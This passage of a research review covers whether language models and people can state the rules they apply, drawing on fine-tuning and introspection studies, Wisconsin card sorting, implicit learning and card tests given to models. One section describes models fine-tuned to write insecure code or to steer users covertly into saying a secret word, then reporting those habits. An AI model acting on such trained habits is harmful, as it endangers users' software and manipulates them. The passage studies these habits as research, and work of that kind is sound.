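| Outputs from a mixture of two unnamed functions | Which two functions, from written options | GPT-3.5 poor, but better than the baseline |
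| Single flips of biased coins | The coin's bias | Low accuracy, but models trained on an 80% coin gave 80% a higher probability than models trained on a 70% coin |
| Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | GPT-3.5 gave the right value 80% probability, where guessing would give 50% |

A model might answer "x + 14" just because such functions are common. To check for this, the researchers measured how often the model gave the same answer when asked about a different name. The models did better than this baseline, so their statements depended on what they had learned about each name. GPT-3.5 could also state functions with unusual constants, such as x + 883, which are less likely to have appeared in its earlier training data.

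The unnamed mixture is the clearest failure. GPT-3.5 learned to produce the outputs almost perfectly but usually couldn't pick out the two functions behind them. A name gives the model something to associate with the rule during training, and it lets a question refer to that rule. Without a name, the model may have learned a way of answering that it doesn't use when asked about functions.

The researchers gave both models four tasks, leaving out the named functions to save money, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four. On three of them, GPT-4 had learned the training task no better than GPT-3.5. As in ArticulateRules, the larger model's advantage was in stating what it had learned.

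Fine-tuning doesn't prevent a model from stating a rule. GPT-3.5 did worse when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it, and it essentially failed on the tasks about cities, coins and hidden digits. However, they didn't try to optimise the prompts, and the fine-tuned models had seen many more examples.

### Models that describe their own habits

*Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a model's own behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as choosing a gamble over a guaranteed reward, then asked the models to describe themselves. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models.

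| Trained habit | Model | Example question | Answers that fit the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing gambles | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | Which do you prefer, risk or safety? | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | Is the code you write vulnerable? | 82% |
| Getting a user to say a secret word without saying it first | Gemma 2, 27 billion | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% for "ring", 68% for "spring" |

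These are accurate descriptions of trained behaviour, but a very simple mechanism could produce them. Bozoukov and colleagues got similar results by adding a single fixed vector to the model's activations, whatever the prompt. A vector that pushes the model towards risk could make it choose gambles and answer "risk" when asked which it prefers, without the model using any information about how it chooses. The secret-word result has the same problem, because a model trained to talk around "ring" is likely to favour "ring" in a list.

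The researchers found that the vectors for gambling and insecure code pointed in unrelated directions. When they swapped them, only 10 to 22 per cent of the answers fitted the habit. They suggest that models may take on a separate "persona" for each context instead of having a general awareness of what they do.

### Preferences that common sense can't supply

A single word such as "risk" carries little information, so a model can easily be right for the wrong reason. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) used rules made of random numbers. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Every option had five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each. The character always took the option with the higher weighted total.

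Suppose a character's weights are 80 for floor area and −100 for noise, and two condos differ only in those attributes. If one condo is larger by half of the possible range, it gains 40 points, so the character will choose it unless it is also noisier by more than 40 per cent of the possible range. The models were given 50 choices per character but never the weights.

The researchers used the models' new choices to estimate the weights that the models applied, and measured how well these correlated with the weights that the models reported in separate prompts. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no relation.

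| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Applied weights and intended weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Applied weights and the untrained model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Applied weights and the trained model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same after training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The second row gives a baseline for guessing. An untrained model would report ordinary preferences, such as a liking for high ceilings, and these were almost unrelated to the random weights. The trained models must therefore have drawn on what they had learned. Their reports were still rough, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation in the applied weights, and 0.74 for about 55 per cent.

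The result in the last row compares well with that of GPT-3, which learned little from correct explanations. Training the models on reports about half of the characters improved their reports about the other half. Plunkett and colleagues found that it also helped the models describe preferences that fine-tuning had not instilled.

### Accurate reports arrive late

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models so that they could examine the models' internals. They trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All five learned to choose well, but only the largest accurately reported the weights it had learned to use in choosing. Likewise, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model reported its weights accurately, but the small one did not.

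In a tuned version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the model's choices improved earlier in training than its reports did. At the 1,000th checkpoint (a saved stage of training), the correlation between applied and intended weights was 0.82, but the correlation between applied and reported weights was only 0.25. By the 3,000th, they were 0.92 and 0.83. A researcher who stopped at the earlier checkpoint would have found a model that applied a rule but couldn't state it. When the model could reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout, though this was a single run.

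Before any training on the characters, all but the smallest Qwen3 models gave reports that matched their choices better than chance. Atkinson and colleagues think common sense guided both the reports and the choices. If so, the models could have been right without examining how they chose. With random weights, which break this link, the trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter models tended to report the opposite of the weights they applied. The researchers can't explain why.

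To find where the preferences were stored, the researchers removed the trained changes layer by layer. In the model that reported accurately, the changes that mattered were five or six layers earlier than in the one that didn't. They then tested a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers. It reported its preference weights badly when training could change every layer, but markedly better when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20.

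This fits the hypothesis that GPT-3 had learned a bare classifier. If training stores a rule close to the output, the parts of the network that write descriptions may not have access to it. Atkinson and colleagues didn't test GPT-3 or discuss that hypothesis, and choosing by five weights is a different task from labelling strings. But their layer experiment makes the hypothesis more credible, because changing where the rule can be stored also changes the quality of the reports.

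They also compared 32 models that reported accurately with 32 that chose equally well but reported badly. In the accurate group, both the choices and the reports depended most on changes in layer 38 of 64. In the other group, the reports also depended most on layer 38, but the choices depended most on layer 49. A measure of overlap between choosing and reporting averaged 0.34 for the accurate group and 0.08 for the other. Some models in different groups had similar scores, so the measure can distinguish the groups but can't reliably classify an individual model. A model with accurate reports and a low score might have produced those reports through a process unconnected to its choices.

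### Why some models state the rule and others don't

Size is the most consistent difference between models that can state their rules and models that can't, but it isn't the whole explanation. The Gemma 2 model that described its preference for gambles had only 9 billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 could report its weights when they were stored early enough.

The amount of training may matter as much. GPT-3 was trained on 800 labelling problems, while GPT-3.5 was trained on about 25,000 distances or 96,000 examples of the named functions. If Qwen3's checkpoints are numbered by training step, with 32 choices per step, its reports were poor after 32,000 choices and good after 96,000. GPT-4o's reports were fair after only 5,000, so a larger model may need less training.

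Models seem to state a rule more easily when it has a common name. "Paris" and "risk" are single words that the models had already learned a great deal about. GPT-3 had to express a relation, such as "at least three times" or "ends with", which was the part it usually got wrong. The models could also report the random weights, which have no common name, but they only had to give numbers for the five attributes listed in the question, not work out which attributes mattered. The models that Liu and colleagues tested had to work that out, and they listed nearly every attribute.

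These experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate any of these causes. A fairer comparison would give each ArticulateRules rule a meaningless name, train a current model on one string at a time, and then ask for the rule with no examples in the prompt. This would show whether GPT-3 failed because the rules were hard to describe or because of the model and the way it was trained.

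### Reading off a rule or guessing one

Even a correct statement of a rule may be a guess rather than a report of the rule the model used. GPT-4 scored 72 per cent on ArticulateRules, but the labelled strings were in the prompt when it stated the rule. It could have worked out the rule again from those strings, without any access to how it had labelled them.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, challenge apparent evidence that Llama 3.1 could monitor itself. In an earlier experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, the model learned to predict labels calculated from its own activations. But simple classifiers given only the input words did as well or better. When Singh and colleagues used labels that no longer tracked the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label.

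Another test is whether a model can predict its own behavior better than other models can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers, and each did so better than other models trained on the same data. A model might do this by working out its answer internally and then describing it, which requires access to its own processing but not knowledge of a rule. For example, a model that labels strings by whether they start with a digit could predict all its labels without being able to state that rule.

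In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with particular words, then asked what its first or second word would be. It learned to answer correctly without being trained on questions about its own answers. But the researchers allowed it to reply only with one of the 50 trained words, so the question may have just triggered the habit the model was supposed to describe.

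Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, accept a weaker standard for introspection. They don't count a model's account of its creative process, but they do count, as a minimal case, a model correctly inferring its own temperature setting. Song and colleagues reply that a model must have access to itself that an outsider lacks. The experiment with random weights comes close to meeting this standard, because the prompt for a report contains neither the weights nor any past choices. Singh and colleagues say the experiment has strong controls, but note that the model may still be retrieving a stored fact about its preferences instead of observing itself as it chooses. A stored fact is enough for a stated rule to match the applied one, but it may not be if the behaviour later changes and the stored fact does not.

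Researchers can avoid the problem of clues in the input by altering a model's activations directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added patterns representing particular concepts to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they noticed. They sometimes did, though he calls the ability "highly unreliable". Singh and colleagues repeated the test on open models and added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, for example by telling the model it was obsessed with that concept. In these trials too, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported that their activations had been changed. When the researchers offered "the prompt did it" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish the effect of the prompt from a change to its activations. The models may have detected something unusual without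 being able to identify the cause.

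## Card-sorting patients, and people who follow rules they cannot state

Psychologists found both mismatches in people long before language models existed. According to a much-repeated clinical observation, some patients with damage to the frontal lobes, at the front of the brain, can state the right rule for sorting cards while sorting by another. Healthy people and patients with severe memory loss also learn to classify by rules they can't describe. Clinicians rarely counted the patients who said one thing and did another. Experiments on unstated knowledge produced plenty of data, but the researchers may not have asked people the right questions.

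### One run of the card test

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, four key cards lie in front of a person, showing one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The person places each card from a deck under one of the four, and the examiner answers only "right" or "wrong". The rule is to match by colour, shape or number, but the examiner doesn't reveal which. According to *Brenda Milner* (Kolb, 2022), a history of the work that made the test famous, the examiner changes the rule without warning after ten right sorts in a row, which make up one category, and the test ends when the person has completed six categories or used all 128 cards.

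Suppose a patient has just sorted ten cards correctly by colour, and the rule has changed to shape. The table shows what happens on the next four cards if the patient keeps matching by colour.

| Card | Key card with the same colour | Key card with the same shape | Key card with the same number | The examiner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 red crosses | Triangle | Crosses | Stars | Wrong |
| 1 green circle | Stars | Circles | Triangle | Wrong |
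| 4 green stars | Stars | Stars | Circles | Right |
| 3 blue triangles | Circles | Triangle | Crosses | Wrong |

Nobody can avoid the first error, because nothing has yet shown that the rule has changed. The errors on the second and fourth cards are perseverative, meaning that the patient keeps sorting by the old rule after feedback has shown that it no longer holds. The third card goes in the same pile whether sorted by colour or by shape, so the patient hears "right" while still using the old rule.

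*Multiple Levels of Control Processes for Wisconsin Card Sorts* describes the deck as two sets of 64 cards. Each set contains every combination of four colours, four shapes and four numbers once, so 16 of the 64 match one of the four key cards in both colour and shape. After the rule changes from colour to shape, a person who keeps sorting by colour will therefore be right on a quarter of the cards. A person who places every card at random will also be right on about a quarter, so the total number of errors can't distinguish a patient who holds on to an old rule from one who has no rule.

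### Milner's patients before and after surgery

Brenda Milner gave the test to patients at the Montreal Neurological Institute, where Wilder Penfield and his colleagues removed parts of the brain to treat epilepsy. According to a Spanish-language summary of her 1963 paper, *Effects of Different Brain Lesions on Card Sorting*, she tested 71 patients before and after their operations, and another 23 who had had surgery some time earlier. Eighteen of the 71 lost tissue from the dorsolateral (upper outer) part of the frontal lobe, and the other 53 served as a comparison group.

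Kolb gives the average scores by site, taken from the chapter that Milner published in 1964.

| Tissue removed | Categories before | Categories after | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsolateral frontal | 3.3 | 1.4 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Orbitofrontal (the underside of the frontal lobe) and temporal | 5.3 | 4.9 | 24.7 | 27.6 |
| Areas further back | 4.5 | 4.6 | 39.8 | 31.0 |

The dorsolateral group averaged 3.3 categories before the operation and almost two fewer afterwards. No patient then got past the third category, so they must all have sorted the whole deck of 128 cards, and their average of 73 errors is a rate of 57 per cent. A patient who completed the colour category and then kept sorting by colour would make about 88 errors, and one who placed cards at random would make about 96. The average patient did better than either, which suggests that the patients partly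 failed to switch, or that only some of them had the problem. Milner attributed the extra errors to perseveration.

Before surgery, the dorsolateral group already made 15 to 30 more errors than the other groups. Kolb calls this deficit small and non-significant, though his table marks the difference in errors as significant. Epilepsy that starts in the frontal lobe may have disturbed its function for years. But the before-and-after comparison still supports the main result, since patients who lost tissue further back made fewer errors after surgery, and the dorsolateral patients made many more.

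It is less clear which parts of the frontal lobes matter. The Spanish summary reports no significant difference between the left and right sides, but Teuber's *Unity and Diversity of Frontal Lobe Functions* (1972), summarising Milner's work up to 1971, reports somewhat greater and more lasting deficits after surgery on the left. Later studies found frontal patients who sorted normally and patients with damage elsewhere who did not. Frontal patients do no worse at card sorting than uninjured people once researchers match the two groups on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The test therefore does not reliably detect frontal damage in an individual, although perseveration does occur after such damage.

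### Did anyone count the patients who said the rule?

Later writers report that Milner noticed some of her patients could say what the test required and still perseverated. They usually cite her 1963 paper or her 1964 chapter, often together with Hans-Lukas Teuber, Alexander Luria, and Konow and Pribram. But the observations they group together differ. One patient may name the three possible ways of sorting, another may remark that a card is in the wrong place while putting it there, and a third may say which rule is currently correct.

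A patient's stated rule differs from the applied one only if the patient names the current rule and then sorts by another. A patient who names colour, shape and number has only listed the possible rules, and one who knows that a sort is wrong may not know which other rule to use. The usual summary, that frontal patients "know the rule", fits the first case but is often based on the other two.

Teuber mainly contributed an interpretation. In a 1964 chapter in the same volume as Milner's, he proposed that a frontal patient can still foresee a course of events but can't picture himself as someone who might act in it. Luria, a Soviet neuropsychologist, described patients who could repeat an instruction, such as to squeeze a rubber bulb at a signal, but then didn't follow it. He thought their speech no longer regulated their movements. One patient he studied with Karl Pribram and E. D. Homskaya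 failed to carry out compound instructions for reasons other than misunderstanding them. That patient also had damage beyond the frontal lobes.

Konow and Pribram (1970), in *Error recognition and utilization produced by injury to the frontal cortex*, describe one patient who recognised her mistakes on a simple drawing task but did not use them to correct what she did. The task was not card sorting, and she did not state a rule.

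The largest relevant group is the 35 patients with frontal damage tested by Stuss, Levine and colleagues (2000). *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test Performance in Patients with Focal Frontal and Posterior Brain Damage* reports that "many" patients named the three sorting categories without prompting, but gives no number. These patients named the possible rules rather than the current one. No one seems to have published the share of frontal patients who name the current rule and break it. An examiner would only need to ask "What is the rule now?" every few cards and compare the answer with the next sorts. Psychologists have done something similar with young children, who can name the new rule of a simpler card game and keep sorting by the old one.

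Milner did count broken rules on another test, in which patients used a stylus to find a hidden path across a board of 100 nail heads. A loud click marked every wrong step, and patients then had to go back to the previous nail head. They were also not allowed to move diagonally. Kolb reports that frontal patients broke these rules far more often than other patients or healthy people. In a later drawing test, patients had to invent designs that did not depict anything. One frontal patient made four similar designs in several minutes and, when encouraged to draw something else, drew three stick figures. These patients had been told the rules, so they can't have broken them because they failed to discover them. But they may have forgotten them, since nobody reports asking patients to repeat the rules when they broke them.

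### Telling patients the rules, and announcing each change

If patients perseverate because they haven't worked out the possible rules or noticed a change of rule, giving them that information should make them stop. In 1976 Hazel Nelson published a version of the card test that removes much of the uncertainty. She kept only cards that match one key card by colour, another by shape and a third by number. Of the 64 cards, 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 do this, and each shows unambiguously which rule the patient is using. She also told patients whenever the rule changed. Nyhus and Barcelo (2009) list her version among several modifications of the test.

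Stuss and colleagues compared different amounts of help in the same people. Every patient first sorted all 128 cards in the ordinary way. The examiner then named the three ways to sort the cards, and the patients sorted 64 more. Before a last set of 64, the examiner reminded them of the three rules and asked them to begin with colour, then announced each change of rule without naming the new one.

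| Site of the damage | Patients | Ordinary test | Told the three rules | Also told of each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right dorsolateral frontal | 6 | Impaired | Impaired | Better, but weaker than most groups |
| Left dorsolateral frontal | 6 | Impaired | Impaired | Better, but weaker than most groups |
| Upper inner surface of the frontal lobes | 13 | Most impaired | Most impaired | Better, still many perseverative errors |
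| Lower inner surface of the frontal lobes | 10 | Normal | Lost hold of the right rule more often | Normal |
| Outside the frontal lobes | 11 | Normal | Normal | Normal |

Stuss and colleagues concluded that most frontal patients have the knowledge and fail to use it. The middle condition supports this only in part. A patient who knows that the options are colour, shape and number still has to infer the current one from "right" and "wrong", so a patient who fails there may have trouble using feedback. By contrast, in a study by Stratta and others, 62 per cent of the schizophrenia patients who had sorted badly improved when told the three rules, which suggests that some of them had not known the options.

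The last condition is a better test because once the examiner has announced a change, the old rule is wrong by definition and the patient has only two others to choose from. Patients with damage to the upper inner surface still made many sorts that matched the old rule. They and the patients with right dorsolateral damage were also the most likely to repeat exactly the sort that the examiner had just called wrong. Few patients without frontal damage did this at any stage, and Stuss and colleagues regard it as the truest sign of frontal damage.

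The announcements helped the three impaired groups, which completed more than twice as many categories as in the set where they knew only the options. Some of this improvement was probably due to practice, as Stuss and colleagues acknowledge, because the announced changes always came last, after 192 cards. The announcements also brought the patients without frontal damage close to the maximum score, which makes this version of the test less useful for detecting frontal damage.

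The study most directly tested whether patients would ignore a stated rule only during the first category of the last set, when the examiner had explicitly asked them to sort by colour. The published scores combine these sorts with everything that followed, so they can't be used to tell whether any patient broke that instruction by sorting by shape.

One group, patients with damage to the lower inner surface, sorted normally at first but got worse after they learned the three rules. They more often made an error after three or more correct sorts in a row, on average 2.6 times in 64 cards compared with 1.7 times in 128, which is three times the rate per card. Stuss and colleagues suspect that the explanation made these patients reflect on something they had been doing automatically. The effect went away when the examiner announced the changes, and more than half of the healthy people also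 made such an error at least once in that condition, so it is a modest effect in ten people.

### Errors without a rule behind them

In 2002 Francisco Barceló and Robert Knight argued that perseveration is only part of the problem caused by frontal damage. After the rule changes, even a perfect sorter has to guess between two alternatives and will sometimes guess wrong. Barceló and Knight separated these useful errors from random ones, in which a person abandons a rule that feedback has just confirmed. Someone who keeps doing this has no stable applied rule. Patients with damage to the outer side of the frontal lobes made more random errors and more perseverative errors than uninjured people.

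The usual scoring can hide this. Under the method of Stuss and colleagues, an error counts as perseveration if it matches the old rule in any way. If the rule has changed from colour to shape, a person who places cards at random will put a quarter of them under the key card of the same colour, and three-quarters of those placements will be wrong. That is 3/16 of all placements, and 12/16 of all placements are wrong, so a quarter of a random sorter's errors will count as perseveration. Perseverative errors are convincing evidence that someone is still following the old rule only if they make up well over a quarter of all errors.

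Nine of the 35 frontal patients in that study never completed the first category, so they had no old rule to return to. For them, the researchers treated the first clear wrong sort as the start of a rule and counted later sorts of the same kind as perseverative. This is a reasonable measure of rigidity, but it means that some "perseverative errors" in the literature come from patients who never had the right rule, and so could hardly have known it and ignored it.

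Kevin Dunbar and Deborah Sussman offered another explanation in 1995. They had healthy people sort cards while doing a second task that occupied their short-term memory for words, and these people performed much like frontal patients. Someone who forgets what the examiner said two cards ago may fall back on the old rule even if their control of action is intact. Stuss and colleagues doubt that one memory deficit could explain all of their own results, since patients with damage in different places failed in different ways.

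### Repeating an instruction and ignoring it

John Duncan's work on goal neglect, published with colleagues in 1996, avoids most of these problems because the experimenter gives the whole rule in advance. Pairs of letters and digits appear side by side, and the person reads out the letters on one side only. Late in each trial, a plus sign means "read the right side from now on" and a minus sign means "read the left". Some people ignore the sign on trial after trial, although they can explain at the end what it meant. Duncan and colleagues found this in patients with frontal damage and in uninjured people with low scores on tests of fluid intelligence, but seldom in people with high scores. Pointing out the omission was often enough to make them comply. This is the best human example of a rule stated but not applied. However, people usually gave their explanation after the trials, so it doesn't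 show that they had the instruction in mind when the sign appeared.

### Learning a grammar from strings of letters

The classic experiments on the reverse mismatch began in 1967, when Arthur Reber asked students to memorise strings of letters such as T, P, V, X and S. The strings came from an artificial grammar that worked like a map of one-way streets, each marked with a letter. Every route from the entrance to the exit spelled a permitted string. Reber then told the students that the strings had followed rules and asked them to sort new strings into permitted and forbidden ones. They got about 79 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but could say little about the rules. Reber called this implicit learning and concluded that the students had absorbed the structure of the grammar without being aware of it.

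A small invented grammar shows what else they might have learned. Every permitted string is a T, then any number of S's, then X and V. Someone who memorises TXV, TSXV and TSSXV, and notices only which letters stand next to each other, will correctly accept TSSSXV, because all its pairs are familiar, and correctly reject TVX, because TV and VX are not. SXV would distinguish this person from someone who had learned the rule, because it has only familiar pairs but lacks the opening T.

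In a 1990 study by Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau, people who had studied only pairs of letters judged new strings about as well as people who had studied whole strings. Learners were better at rejecting strings with a forbidden pair than strings with permitted pairs in the wrong places. When asked directly which pairs they had seen, they could often tell. On this account, the learners applied a rough rule about pairs and could have stated much of it if asked about pairs instead of "the rules".

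In 1992, Barbara Knowlton, Seth Ramus and Larry Squire tested amnesic patients, who have great difficulty forming new conscious memories. The patients studied strings from an artificial grammar and then judged whether new strings followed the same grammar. They did about as well as a healthy comparison group, with both groups between 60 and 70 per cent correct, but they were worse at recognising which strings they had seen. Knowlton and colleagues concluded that people can learn to classify without relying on conscious memory of the examples.

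This result concerns memory of the examples more than the ability to state a rule. Healthy people remembered the example strings better than the patients did but classified new ones no better, which is evidence against the idea that everyone was comparing each new string with consciously remembered ones. It doesn't show what rule either group applied. Accuracy of 60 to 70 per cent is also far from mastery of the grammar, and a vague sense that certain pairs look familiar could produce it.

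### Predicting the weather

Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Squire followed in 1996 with a task in which no rule gives the right answer every time. A screen shows one, two or three cards from a set of four, each with a geometric pattern, and the person predicts rain or sunshine. Each card is followed by sunshine at its own rate, from roughly 25 to 75 per cent, and the computer shows the outcome after every prediction. People improve with practice, though they often feel that they are guessing.

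The researchers compared amnesic patients with people who had Parkinson's disease, which damages a system deep in the brain that includes the striatum. Over the first 50 trials, the amnesic patients learned to predict the weather as well as healthy people, but they did badly on questions about the session itself, such as what the screen had looked like. The Parkinson's patients remembered the session normally but did not learn to predict the weather over those trials. This is a double dissociation, in which each group does badly at a task the other does well. Milner had found one in language. Left frontal patients produced fewer words in a fluency test than left temporal patients (35 against 58), but remembered verbal material better (18.9 against 12.4).

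A double dissociation is much stronger evidence than a single impairment, because one task being harder can't explain both impairments. This result separates learning to predict from remembering the session. It leaves open whether the amnesic patients could have described what they were doing, because remembering the session is different from stating the rule behind one's predictions. A Parkinson's patient could recall the cards perfectly without stating which of them mean rain.

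People may be using a simple rule in this task too. Suppose one card appears on half the trials, goes with sunshine on three-quarters of them, and sunshine is as common as rain overall. A person who predicts sunshine whenever that card appears, and rain otherwise, will be right 75 per cent of the time while ignoring the other three cards. Mark Gluck, Daphna Shohamy and Catherine Myers examined individual choices in 2002 and found that many people relied on simple strategies, such as learning only the trials on which only one card appeared. Their choices fitted such strategies better than the full set of probabilities.

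Later experiments also narrowed the claim about Parkinson's disease. In 2004 Shohamy and colleagues gave patients a version in which they saw the cards and the weather together, with nothing to predict and no feedback during training. The patients learned this version normally. Their difficulty seems to be with learning from being told "right" or "wrong". People also learn the rule in the Wisconsin test from this kind of feedback.

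### What better questions find

Ben Newell and David Shanks reviewed this field in 2014 and argued that psychologists had been too quick to call knowledge unconscious. A person may fail to report something because the question was vague, came too late, or concerned something that had not influenced the behaviour. They proposed that a test of awareness should be reliable, relevant to the behaviour, immediate, and sensitive enough to detect weak or partial knowledge. Many demonstrations of unconscious knowledge do not meet these criteria.

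Their point about relevance affects how to interpret a famous experiment. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Only 12 per cent chose the pair on the far left, while 40 per cent chose the one on the far right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when asked. The shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and kept the latest pair as long as it seemed no worse than the one before. If so, position affected the choice only through the order of comparison, and shoppers who denied choosing by position were telling the truth. The experiment would then not be a clear example of people applying a rule they can't state.

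Sensitivity matters more in the laboratory tasks. In a gambling game with four decks of cards, Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported in 1997 that players began to avoid the losing decks before they could explain why. When Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game in 2004 with detailed questions about each deck, players who chose well could usually also report which decks were better, and often knew more than their choices showed. For the weather task, David Lagnado and colleagues asked people at intervals how much they relied on each card. Their ratings agreed reasonably well with how much each card influenced their predictions.

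Don Dulany, Richard Carlson and Gerald Dewey tried something similar with artificial grammars in 1984. After each judgement, people marked the part of the string that made it permitted or forbidden. The marks implied a set of rules, many of them only partly correct, but together these rules predicted how accurate the judgements were without assuming any hidden knowledge. Reber and his colleagues replied that the procedure forces people to mark something even if they judged by feel, so it may produce the explanation it is meant to uncover. Mittal's questions to language models about their safety rules have the same problem. Asking a question repeatedly may also teach people to pay attention to what it mentions.

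Dulany's result is still hard to dismiss. An explanation invented afterwards should agree with the judgement on that string, but there is no reason its validity for other strings should match the accuracy of the person's judgements. But the two can match well on average even when the marks explain individual judgements badly. A stricter test would use a person's marks on one set of strings to predict their answers to another set, as researchers do to find the rule a model applies.

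Defenders of separate learning systems rely on the results from amnesic patients because those results do not depend on how well anyone answers questions about rules. In 1998, Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki offered another explanation for a similar result with patterns of dots. In their mathematical model, a person stores every example and compares each new item with all of them. Amnesia makes the stored examples blurrier. This greatly harms recognition, because the person has to distinguish an old item from close neighbours. It does less harm to classification, which only requires that an item resemble the stored examples more than it resembles other things. A single memory store can therefore produce near-normal classification and poor recognition. Zaki combined the published studies in 2004 and found that amnesic patients were also somewhat worse at classification, as the model predicts.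 The model doesn't by itself explain the results from Parkinson's patients, whose memory for the session was good.

Zoltán Dienes and others have replied to the sceptics with a different test. If people classify strings better than chance when they say they are guessing, some of their knowledge is unavailable to them at that moment. Dienes and colleagues found such above-chance guessing with artificial grammars in 1995. Newell and Shanks can answer that people say "guess" when they have a little confidence, which a finer scale would detect. Dienes and Ryan Scott later distinguished knowing that a string is right from knowing what makes it right. People in their experiments often attributed a correct judgement to intuition, meaning that they were aware of the judgement and had some confidence in it but could give no rule for it. This is closer to applying an unstated rule than Reber's original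 claim was, because it doesn't require the knowledge to be wholly unconscious. The experiments still don't identify the rule people applied, and familiarity with pairs of letters remains a serious candidate.

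## Card-sorting tests given to language models

Researchers can give a language model the Wisconsin test as text. The prompt describes a card and the four key cards, the model picks a key card, and the next message begins with "correct" or "incorrect". Earlier cards and answers normally stay in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to remember them as a patient does. Kennedy and Nowak (2024), in *Cognitive Flexibility of Large Language Models*, found that some models failed to switch between tasks within one conversation, although they succeeded at the same tasks in separate conversations. Later studies report results ranging from near-random sorting to scores higher than people's.

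### Open models that sorted almost at random

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave 102 cards to six text models and two models that saw pictures. As in Nelson's version for patients, no card was ambiguous, so each sort showed which rule the model had used, if any. The researchers tried three prompts. One closely followed the instructions for people, another added examples and a strategy, and the last set out the strategy under headings.

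| Model | Human instructions | Strategy added | Strategy under headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 31% | 28% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 31% | 50% | 40% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 12% | 34% | 22% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 31% | 41% | 20% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 30% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | 32% | 48% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion (pictures) | 41% | 38% | 35% |
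| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion (pictures) | 34% | 35% | 34% |

Healthy adults get about 77 per cent right, a figure the researchers took from a 1997 study with a longer test. With the human instructions, six of the eight models scored between 30 and 34 per cent. Choosing one of the three rules at random for every card would give 33 per cent, so most of these models seem not to have applied any rule consistently.

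The strategy was to keep the same rule after "correct" and try a different one after "incorrect". Following it exactly would produce about two errors at each change of rule, because the first sort is always wrong and each later try has an even chance of being right. That is about 11 errors in 102 cards, or nearly 90 per cent correct. The best model given the strategy got 52 per cent. The models had a usable strategy in the prompt and did not follow it, though nobody checked whether they could repeat it.

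Seeing more cards under the same rule did not make the models more accurate. Some improved slightly after a change of rule and then got worse again. The accuracy of all six text models fell as the conversation went on. These models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, so they probably had access to the feedback but used it badly.

Perseverative errors made up at most 10 per cent of sorts for any model and prompt, compared with 12 per cent for people. De Langis and colleagues conclude that the models rarely perseverated because they rarely learned a rule. But a model that sorted cards at random would match the previous rule on about 20 per cent of them. The researchers must therefore have left out many sorts that matched the previous rule, probably those made before a model had learned that rule, so their figures can't be compared with Stuss and colleagues' broader count in patients.

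Some prompt templates printed in the paper also contain a mistake. In an example of sorting by count, the answer marked correct puts two yellow triangles with four green triangles, which is sorting by shape. If the researchers used these templates in the test, the mistake may have lowered some scores.

### Reasoning before each card

Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, tested three commercial models from 2024 and reached the opposite conclusion. Each model sorted 64 cards ten times in each of four conditions. The cards were either text or pictures, and the model either answered immediately or wrote out its reasoning first. The rule changed after ten correct sorts in a row. The table gives the share of correct sorts, calculated from the published error counts.

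| Model | Text, immediate answer | Text, reasoning first | Pictures, immediate answer | Pictures, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 85% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% | 84% | 35% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39% | 87% | 57% | 85% |

Thirty healthy people aged 20 to 35 got 85 per cent right. The models matched that score when they reasoned about text cards, but did little better than the open models when they answered immediately. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced shapes, colours and numbers with the orbits, atmospheres and moons of alien planets, so the models weren't just recalling descriptions of the test.

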